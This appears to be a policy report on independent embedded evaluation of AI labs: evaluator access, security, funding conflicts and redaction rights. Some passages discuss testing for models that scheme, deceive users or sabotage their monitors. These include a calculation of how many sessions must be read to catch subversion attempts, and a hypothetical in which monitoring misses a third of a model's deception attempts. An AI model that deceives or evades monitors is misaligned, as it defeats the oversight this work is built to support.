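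An outsider who has only the finished model can partly investigate the claim about tests, but not the other claims. Checking those requires reading training records, logs of internal use and the monitors' output. Apollo adds that a lab's product teams have little reason to become expert in scheming, whereas an outside evaluator such as Apollo can build that expertise and use it at several labs. It admits that this works only if many labs take part.

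*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which the think tank Brookings published soon after the labs made their commitments, takes the opposing view. It focuses on how to make sure that the results are useful. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatability is particularly hard to achieve in embedded work, because a second team can repeat a test only if the lab lets it in too.

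One transcript of a model sabotaging its monitor would disprove Apollo's claim about internal use, but no practical amount of reading can prove it. If a fraction *p* of sessions contains an attempt at subversion, an evaluator who reads *n* sessions chosen at random has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of seeing at least one. If one session in 100,000 contains an attempt, an evaluator who reads 10,000 sessions has about a 10 percent chance of seeing one. A 95 percent chance would require reading about 300,000, even if the evaluator recognised every attempt. A lab may run far more sessions than that, so evaluators have to use software to read most of them and show that the software works.

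An evaluator with deep access can still be unsure what the evidence means. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers cannot assess it themselves.

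Apollo and Brookings therefore disagree less than they seem to. Evaluators need access to assess claims about training and internal use, but the August investigation shows that access can settle little when the lab has already selected the material. Apollo seems to accept this. In its principles for embedded evaluations, it proposed that evaluators organise their work around the lab's safety claims, try to verify or falsify each one, and publish the result, so a lab would get no credit merely for granting access.

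This design misses any kind of failure that neither the lab nor the evaluator has imagined, because nobody will write a claim denying it and nobody will check for it. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to look for such "unknown unknowns" as well. METR can do some of this because it is free to set priorities, but only within one OpenAI training run.

### Security and confidentiality

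An evaluator that holds a lab's secrets becomes a target for anyone who wants them. METR sorts its data into four classes, from least to most sensitive. The first is what it has already published, and the second is unpublished work on public models. The third covers results and passwords for private models, hidden reasoning and models without safeguards. The fourth covers information about a lab's model designs, training methods, release dates and internal incidents. Deeper access gives an evaluator more data in the last two classes, which it must keep from most of its own staff as well as from outsiders.

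In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, an attacker stole a key to public models from an application that a researcher had put on a personal server, and used it to spend about $600,000 in computing credits over three weeks. METR failed to notice partly because its normal tests also use a lot of computing, and partly because the lab had donated the credits, so there was no bill. In May, a group that may have wanted access to advanced models searched METR's systems for weaknesses. Around the same time, a fault in METR's public transcript viewer made some sensitive model output accessible, though METR believes nobody took it.

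METR hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems and paid consultants for further testing. A university group with three researchers would struggle to do the same, so security requirements are likely to favour evaluators that are already large. These requirements may also make labs more reluctant to share anything remotely.

Working inside a lab removes part of this problem. Charnock and colleagues point out that a remote evaluator needs passwords and connections that an attacker could exploit, whereas embedded staff can use the lab's own devices in a secure room. Inspectors from the European Central Bank already work in lockable offices inside banks, with read-only access to the relevant systems. The deepest access may therefore be safer in this respect than shallower access over the internet.

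Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs log evaluators' activity and screen what they take out of the building. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but they give the evaluator less privacy. A lab that can see which records an evaluator has opened can guess what the evaluator suspects. It could then prepare its defence early, or fix one embarrassing fault before anyone asks how many others there are. A contract could limit the logs to the security team and forbid sharing them with the staff under evaluation.

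Confidentiality also affects evaluators' careers. Someone who has spent months inside Anthropic leaves knowing things that its rivals would like to know. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators may join a competitor, like the year that some senior American bank examiners must wait before working for a bank they supervised. This would reassure labs but make the job less attractive to researchers whose other offers come mostly from labs. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it must also keep what it learns at one from reaching the other.

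Labs take legal risks too. A US court once ordered Capital One, a bank, to hand over a consultant's confidential report on a security breach, and a court could demand an AI evaluator's notes in the same way. As long as embedded assessment is voluntary, a lab that allows it creates evidence its more secretive competitors don't. Charnock and colleagues accept that this may discourage labs, but they think labs mostly have to bear the risk, because an assessment is meant to find out what is wrong.

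### Researchers without a contract

An independent security researcher found the fault in METR's transcript viewer and reported it, and METR paid a reward. People who look for faults in AI models have often been less sure of a friendly reception. To test a safeguard, they may have to try to break it. A lab's terms of service can prohibit this, and the lab may close their accounts or threaten to sue.

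In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers who work in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The first is a legal safe harbour, in which labs promise not to take legal action against these researchers. The second is a technical safe harbour, which would protect them from losing their accounts. This matters more in daily work because a lab can suspend an account in seconds, without going to a judge. To keep labs from protecting only researchers they like, independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies, and researchers could appeal against a suspension.

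It is hard to tell a researcher from an attacker, since both may send the same request for help with a dangerous pathogen. Advance registration would help, but it would also bring back some of the selection the proposal is meant to avoid. A safe harbour protects people who use the public interface but gives them no additional access, so it could not have helped anyone investigate the training records behind the Hugging Face incident.

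Labs have since adopted parts of the idea, mainly by paying outsiders to find certain kinds of fault. In 2024 Anthropic invited selected researchers to look for ways round its safeguards, and in 2025 OpenAI ran a similar programme for biological risks, with an application process and a non-disclosure agreement. Participants have permission to attack the model, but the lab decides who takes part and what they test. A programme that rewards people for breaking biological safeguards doesn't protect a researcher who wants to study whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to poor patients.

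The commitments of autumn 2026 concern organisations that a lab has selected. More than 100 researchers and practitioners who signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asked labs to broaden access for independent researchers as well. Broader access would also provide a check on the embedded evaluators. If METR or Apollo overlooked a problem visible in the released model, a researcher with no obligations to the lab could still find it.

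## Who should pay, and what else makes an evaluator dependent?

Researchers without a contract can criticise a lab freely, partly because the lab doesn't pay them or give them special access it could take away. An embedded evaluator needs both a salary and the lab's continued permission to be there. The best evidence on how much such dependence changes what people report comes from medicine and pollution control.

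### Sponsors and results in medicine

Companies pay for many of the trials that test their own drugs and devices. Most published trials name their funders, so researchers can compare the results of industry-funded trials with those of others. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a nonprofit network that assesses medical evidence. They combined 75 such comparisons, covering more than 8,000 trials, and found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion.

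*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* also found this pattern. Of the trials funded by industry alone, 92 percent favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 percent of those funded jointly by industry and others.

Part of the difference may be innocent. A company that has seen good early results has more reason to pay for a large trial, so its trials should succeed more often. But a sponsor can also make a good result more likely, without anyone writing anything false, by choosing a weak rival treatment for the comparison or measuring the outcome most likely to improve.

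The usual quality checks can miss this kind of influence. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* compared reviews of whether artificial sweeteners affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry were favourable, compared with one of 23 without industry sponsorship. Yet the sweetener industry's reviews were no more likely to have serious methodological weaknesses. Four reviews are a tiny sample, but the result fits the larger pattern. A lab that pays for an evaluation could likewise steer it towards a question with a reassuring answer, and someone checking the evaluator's methods would find nothing wrong.

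### The Gujarat experiment

Comparisons of published trials cannot show the effect of changing who pays. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer to showing it. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict, since auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

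Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, but Duflo and colleagues found that 59 percent did.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants and made four changes:

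- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

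Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by 80 percent. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and most of the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the plant had not hired them. The old system had therefore not simply attracted dishonest people, and replacing the auditors without changing their incentives would probably have achieved little.

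The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues thought the changes depended on each other. Without the repeat measurements, a plant could still have bribed its assigned auditor, and without random assignment, auditors could still have won business by being known as lenient. So the study doesn't show that a central pool would work alone. The researchers also raised the pool's money themselves, so they did not test whether the plants would have paid into it.

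In an AI version, an independent body could hold the money, assign an evaluator to each new model, and pay a second team to repeat a random fifth of the tests. Repeating tests would be easier than in Gujarat, because a saved checkpoint does not change between visits, while a factory's emissions do. But a second team would find it harder to repeat an embedded evaluator's interviews or its judgement of a lab's procedures.

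Randomly assigning evaluators to AI labs would be harder than assigning auditors to plants in Gujarat. Gujarat had 42 audit firms doing nearly identical work in the first year, while AI evaluators are few and specialised. In addition, the Gujarat plants cut their pollution because a regulator could punish them, whereas a lab that receives an unfavourable report can usually carry on.

### When does an evaluator stay silent?

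Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why that might happen.

Suppose an evaluator has an unflattering finding about a lab. Publishing it would improve the evaluator's reputation, and this gain is worth *R*. There is also a chance *q* that the lab would stop hiring the evaluator, and the lab's business is worth *V*. If the evaluator thinks only of its own interests, it publishes when

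*R* > *q* × *V*

With *R* = 2, *q* = 0.3 and *V* = 10, the expected loss of 3 exceeds the gain of 2, so the evaluator stays silent. If it has five clients worth 2 each, offending one carries an expected loss of only 0.6, so it publishes. Even two clients worth 5 each would be enough, because the expected loss would be 1.5.

Having several clients helps only if they react separately. If all five labs dislike evaluators that criticise any lab, one critical report could put all five contracts at the same 30 percent risk, and the expected loss would return to 3.

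The example also leaves out access, which an evaluator cannot replace by finding another client. Only Anthropic can let an evaluator read Anthropic's training records. Suppose the evaluator values this access at 8, counting the research it would no longer be able to do and the standing it would lose without it. Even with five clients, the expected loss from publishing is then 0.3 × (2 + 8) = 3, so the evaluator stays silent again. If it refuses all payment, the expected loss is still 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, which is more than it gains by publishing.

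Evaluators have motives that the formula leaves out, including a wish to prevent harm. A lab that threw out a critic would also attract bad publicity, which should keep *q* low. But refusing a lab's money removes only one source of dependence, which may be the smaller one for an embedded evaluator.

### Direct fees and the Accenture agreement

Direct fees are the simplest way to pay for an evaluation and the closest to the old system in Gujarat. Anthropic chose direct fees for its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, eleven days before the Accord. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to lead tests of Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

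Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly because neither a pooled fund nor government money was yet available. This candour is useful, but it does not change the incentives, because Accenture will know that Anthropic decides whether to renew its work.

The two companies also do other business together. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it advises companies and governments on using AI. A finding that Claude models are unsafe could embarrass Accenture in front of clients and raise questions about its own use of the models. Accenture's planned investment gives it another reason to keep the arrangement, since it may not recover the money if Anthropic chooses someone else.

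Accenture has some advantages as an evaluator. It can hire quickly, and it knows how businesses use AI. It is also a very large company with many clients, so losing one evaluation contract would not threaten its survival, as it might a small nonprofit's. In the terms of the example, *V* may be small compared with Accenture's other income. But the calculation has to include Accenture's whole relationship with Anthropic, and a reader cannot easily estimate what that is worth.

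The choice is harder to defend because Anthropic itself asked in October that evaluators not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture depends on an Anthropic product in its daily work, though it may not depend on Anthropic for its survival. Financial auditors face tighter rules. Duflo and colleagues note that American law restricts the other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would need to cover purchases as well as sales, since Accenture is a major customer of Anthropic.

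Paying evaluators in advance would protect their current fee if a lab disliked the results, but they could still lose the next contract. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which credit rating agencies received payment up front, so a company could no longer wait to see a rating before paying for it.

### Free computing and METR's budget

METR doesn't charge labs for its evaluations. According to its funding statement, it has never accepted money from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens". Tokens are the small units of text by which labs measure and charge for the use of their models. METR uses them for evaluations, other research and engineering.

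Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the main product the labs sell and that METR's supply is worth millions of dollars. METR does not publish a value, but about $600,000 in donated credits were stolen in March and METR was slow to notice, which gives some idea of the scale.

It is hard to object to free tokens for evaluations, since an evaluator has to run a model to test it, and banning them would make charities pay the lab in order to check its product. The case is weaker for free tokens that support METR's general research. In an earlier fundraising post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said that several labs gave it continuing free access for research even when it was not evaluating them, and she listed this among METR's conflicting incentives. A lab could withdraw this access without cancelling any evaluation, and few people outside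 METR would notice.

METR could pay the ordinary price for research tokens and accept free ones only for evaluating the lab that supplies them. It may now be able to afford this. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. A cheaper step would be to publish the value of each lab's tokens every year, so that readers could compare it with METR's cash income.

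METR's money comes mainly from donations. Its named supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Having many donors protects METR just as having many clients would, provided the donors do not all want the same thing.

METR has also tightened its rules on donations. In the earlier post, Barnes said METR was open to donations from lab employees, as long as none came from senior decision-makers and the total was less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading AI companies.

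Transluce, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, set different limits. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows gifts from lab employees and even payment for evaluations, though Transluce had not done any paid evaluations by November 2026. In 2025, 32 percent of its revenue came from employees of Anthropic and 6 percent from employees of OpenAI. These were all unrestricted donations, and none came from the companies themselves.

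These figures create an unusual conflict, because Transluce now assesses OpenAI but has received far more money from people at OpenAI's main rival than from OpenAI's own staff. A critic could suspect Transluce of being too harsh on OpenAI as easily as too lenient. Transluce deals with this mainly through disclosure. It promises to publish the percentages each year, and to state with each set of findings whether the lab, its immediate competitors or their employees have funded Transluce.

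Transluce counts a donor as a lab employee only if the person worked there at the time of the gift. Someone who left Anthropic last year with a large shareholding would not be included in the 32 percent, even though that person might gain more from Anthropic's success than a junior employee would. METR's ban on employee donations does not mention former employees.

### Donors who own shares in a lab

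A donor can profit from a lab without ever having worked there. In a post calling for a congressional investigation of Anthropic, Bass (2026) wrote that METR depends on the growth of Anthropic stock held by Good Ventures, a foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Bass put the stock's value at $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and concluded that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll".

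METR's published record does not support that last claim. METR has taken no money from Anthropic, and its list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, the organisation through which Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give most of their money. But the list ends with "many others", so it is incomplete. METR also grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Coefficient Giving funded when it was called Open Philanthropy.

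Gyges thinks METR has mostly cut that tie, but traced a more recent $10 million to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspected that everyone knew where the money would end up, but admitted having no proof. If the account of the grant is right, some of METR's money does come indirectly from people who have invested in Anthropic, though that is a good deal less than Bass alleged.

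The charge fits some other organisations better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and tests models, lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Its *Support us* page shows grants from Coefficient Giving of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. This openness makes Epoch AI easy to criticise on this point, while an organisation that published nothing might escape criticism.

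Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a damaging report cut Anthropic's value by 1 percent. On Bass's figure, Good Ventures would lose $77 million on its shares. An evaluator that normally received one-thousandth of the foundation's wealth would lose $77,000, and it would hardly suppress a major finding to avoid that. The donor has much more at stake, so the greater danger is that it will choose evaluators whose questions are unlikely to hurt the company.

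This resembles the industrial selection that Bak-Coleman and colleagues described in tobacco research. The donor need not interfere with anyone's work, or even intend to protect its investment. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such funding makes an organisation less able to call for limits on Anthropic, even while Anthropic behaves well and nobody has to tell the organisation to hold back. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its donors fund AI safety.) The argument is plausible but hard to test, because there is no record of the studies that nobody proposed.

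Bass also argued that the same donors fund alarming journalism about AI, and that the alarm generates publicity for Anthropic's models. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that METR must protect the company. If frightening reports help Anthropic, METR would have a financial reason to exaggerate dangers and none to hide them. If they hurt Anthropic, its shareholders would have no financial reason to fund so many. Some reports might help and others hurt, but a critic would then have to say which kind METR has distorted.

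A useful disclosure would therefore cover more than donors' names. Evaluators could ask each large donor whether it holds a significant stake in any lab they assess, and publish the answer. METR's funding statement does not include this information. Donors with private fortunes might refuse to answer, and the evaluator would then have to decide whether to turn down their money.

### Friends, offices and staff

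Gyges considered METR's personal ties to labs a more serious problem than its funding. METR disclosed in one of its reports that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also said it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

Such ties can influence a person who would never take a bribe, because accusing a friend's team of negligence is unpleasant and a friend's explanation is easy to believe. They also help an evaluator find out whom to ask and what a technical term means inside a particular company. METR could move to a separate office relatively easily, but it could not easily avoid these ties, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them have worked together.

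Senior people have also moved between donors, evaluators and labs. Holden Karnofsky co-founded and once ran Open Philanthropy. His profile on METR's former website, *Holden Karnofsky*, disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Fortune (2025) reported that by February 2025 he had joined Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the risks of powerful models.

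METR helped develop the idea behind such policies, which link a lab's safeguards to measurements of what its models can do. It therefore has an intellectual stake in them, and its staff have friends who work on them. A reviewer who had no part in inventing them might more readily ask whether the whole approach works.

Evaluators also have people in common. Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* and pointed out that a METR board member, Rajiv Dattani, had been a founding adviser to Transluce. The chief executive of Guidelight, another member organisation, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, one of METR's funders. These ties don't show that any particular finding is wrong. But METR and Transluce both assess OpenAI, and a reader who sees them agree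 should not treat their assessments as completely independent of each other.

Gyges also objected that METR is much smaller than Anthropic and that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR had told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The size difference concerns capacity more than independence, though an overworked evaluator does rely more on what the lab's staff choose to show it. Gyges is right about access, and METR's new funding doesn't change Anthropic's power to end it.

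Gyges went further and called Dario Amodei's comparison of METR with bank supervisors a "malicious lie" intended to sabotage regulation. The ties do not support that accusation, because Amodei could have named METR simply for having more experience of this work than almost anyone else. More practically, Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. The review would cost little compared with $71 million and would test METR's account of itself.

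### How METR handled its conflicts in November

METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, published on 5 November, shows how METR's rules work in practice. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that over eleven weeks, METR put the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees into the work and conducted about fifteen interviews. It adds that METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis.

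One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Readers might have preferred that the person leave the project, but the disclosure let them judge the problem for themselves.

METR also reported that Anthropic had cancelled a check halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check was about how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR criticised Anthropic's heavy redactions as well, and acknowledged that such criticism could affect its future access to companies.

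This counts against the strongest version of Gyges's charge. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic could have left out the cancelled check. It is weaker evidence about how METR would treat a seriously damaging discovery, because a complaint about redactions harms a lab much less than a report that its model is too dangerous to use. METR had already admitted that its need for good relations with labs shaped its pilot earlier in the year.

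### Gaps in the conflict rules

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's attempt at a common standard for independent evaluations, requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Transluce designed its policy to comply. It bars people from evaluating a lab if they work for it or have a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse or dependant.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found several gaps in the standard. Its employment check misses people who recently worked for the lab, once consulted for it, or have a job offer from it. The standard also does too little about family, friends and former colleagues. Evaluators must disclose if a lab's competitor owns them, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

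He invented a case to show how these gaps combine. A man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. Their father has also invested in the company. During the evaluation of the company, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary, and he writes a favourable report. The case is exaggerated, but a real evaluator might encounter something like each of its elements.

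Most of these gaps have fairly simple remedies. A standard could require people to report job discussions as soon as they begin, as well as any work for the lab in the past few years. It could treat a sibling's shares like a spouse's. METR's disclosure in November shows that an evaluator can report a job offer without abandoning the study. But a rule that barred anyone who had recently worked at a lab from evaluating one would exclude many of the people best able to spot a misleading answer. Evaluators already have to compete with labs' salaries to hire such people.

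Bak-Coleman's remaining objection is that the standard cannot deal with the effect of future access on present findings. An evaluator cannot remove this conflict by changing its own rules, because the lab controls access. A lab could agree to a fixed term of several years and give up the right to end it early except for a serious breach of security or confidentiality. In the worked example, this would keep *q* close to zero until the last year or so, when the evaluator would start to think about renewal. An outside body could then choose the next evaluator, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

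Government money is another way to free evaluators from labs' budgets. METR already receives some from the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. A public grant doesn't depend on a lab's share price, but governments can attach their own priorities to it or cut it, as EPA did when it stopped matching car makers' contributions to the Health Effects Institute. A pooled industry fund would spread the cost among labs and weaken each one's influence, though they might all prefer mild findings.

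| Source of money | Example | Main source of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fees | Anthropic pays Accenture | The lab decides whether to renew the contract |
| Donated computing | Labs give METR free tokens | A lab can withdraw them quietly |
| Philanthropy | Foundations and individuals fund METR | Donors may own shares in labs and choose which questions to fund |
| Pooled industry money | Car makers contribute to the Health Effects Institute | Companies may share an interest in mild findings |
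| Government money | The UK AI Security Institute supports METR | Governments can change their budgets and priorities |

An evaluator could combine several of these sources so that no single funder could close it down. But it would still need each lab's permission to enter, regardless of who funded it.

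## Who decides what the public gets to read?

An evaluator with deep access to a lab's records and funding from people with no stake in the result may still be unable to publish its findings, depending on its contract with the lab. A promise that evaluators can publish independently may mean several things, because a lab can control a report in at least four ways.

### Veto, redaction, delay and approval

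A lab with a veto can block a report or one of its conclusions. A lab with a redaction right can remove non-public information but has to let the rest appear. A lab may also have the right to delay publication or to approve the wording, and the approval right lets it bargain over sentences that contain no secrets. Either a veto or the right to approve wording gives a lab editorial control, the power to decide what a report concludes and whether it appears.

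Suppose an evaluator stages 300 attempts by a model to deceive its users, and the lab's monitoring software misses 100 of them. If the lab could veto publication, it could keep the public from learning that the test had happened. If it could redact the report, it could remove the numbers and the description of the software, leaving a statement that the monitoring had serious gaps. If it could delay publication, readers would get the full figures, but perhaps only after the model's release. If the lab had to approve the wording, it could ask the evaluator to write that the software caught two-thirds of the attempts, which is equally true but sounds much better.

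These powers overlap in practice. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so a lab that can redact any non-public information could remove almost all the evidence from a report. A three-month delay can push publication past the decision the evaluator hoped to inform.

OpenAI's 2025 contracts required assessors to get its written approval before publishing their research, which gave it something close to a veto. The agreements of autumn 2026 give evaluators more freedom to publish. Anthropic announced in October that it could not veto METR's reports but could require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have more limited publication rights than METR. OpenAI's four assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. An evaluator could refuse to delay, but it might hesitate if it hoped for another contract.

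Neither company claimed a general right to approve wording, although OpenAI has a similar power over what its employees tell Apollo Research in conversation. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so publication matters less in its case, though under the terms Mowshowitz quotes it also publishes some findings.

### The November assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November shows how much a lab can remove without a veto over publication. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work began before Anthropic announced its "narrow" redactions, and METR wrote that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on that material.

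Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The published evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's version of an index, designed by Epoch AI, that combines the results of many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated scores on this index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the tasks are, and METR thought most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally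 well. When METR included models from every developer, its estimate was 1.4.

Someone with only these numbers could reasonably believe that Anthropic had barely sped up, or that its pace had nearly tripled. METR settled on about two partly because of evidence it could not show. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in method that get more from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

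The analysis of bottlenecks may be the most important missing material. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as one of METR's central conclusions that it saw no bottleneck that would prevent progress from accelerating further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Without the analysis, readers have to take one of the assessment's more alarming conclusions almost entirely on trust.

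Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, added on X that the details were commercially sensitive. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said he agreed with many of its conclusions. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

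Anthropic's reason for the cuts is plausible, since a rival that learned which part of training had improved most would know where to spend its own money. But the cuts also protect Anthropic's lead, so a reader cannot tell whether the company made them for that reason or to avoid speeding up a dangerous race. In its favour, Anthropic let METR freely share its main conclusions about risk, which were hardly reassuring.

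The report also influenced people despite its gaps. Mowshowitz wrote that it led many readers to expect faster progress. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had not worked on the assessment or seen the full version, concluded from the public text that Anthropic had already crossed one of its own safety thresholds. Both of them trusted METR, but a reader who did not would have found little in the public version to convince them.

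### What Anthropic told the public in August

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the two conditions of the threshold Cotra had in mind, which is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation caused the speed-up, rather than extra computing power or other inputs. A speed-up slightly below twofold therefore means something different under the policy from one slightly above it.

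In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that a leading indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

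The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but it left out Anthropic's doubt about whether the figure was above or below two. This omission is harder to defend than the November redactions, because learning of that doubt could not help a competitor train a better model. Better terms for evaluators could not have prevented it, since Anthropic was writing its own report. An evaluator that had read the private version could only point out the difference later.

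In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers had waited about three months for this assessment. If METR's central estimate is right, three months of progress in 2026 equaled about six months at the earlier pace.

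Cotra noticed that, in the same week, Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended its securities filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

### Criticism that Anthropic did not stop

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports for a year by then, and its verdicts had varied. In October 2025, it read both the full and redacted drafts of a report on the risk of Anthropic's models sabotaging the company's work, and judged the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). In March 2026, it reviewed a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly (METR, 2026).

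The review of May 2026 was much less favourable. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. It said Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. In its own assessment six months later, METR gave that criticism considerable weight.

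METR still accepted the conclusion, but for other reasons. Its own tests suggested that the model could not do such research, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

The reviewers published two versions of their review, one responding to the report as they first received it and one anticipating Anthropic's corrections, and recommended the first to readers. This practice is useful because if a lab could quietly correct its report before the review appeared, the criticism would look mistaken and readers would not learn how well the lab reasons when nobody is checking.

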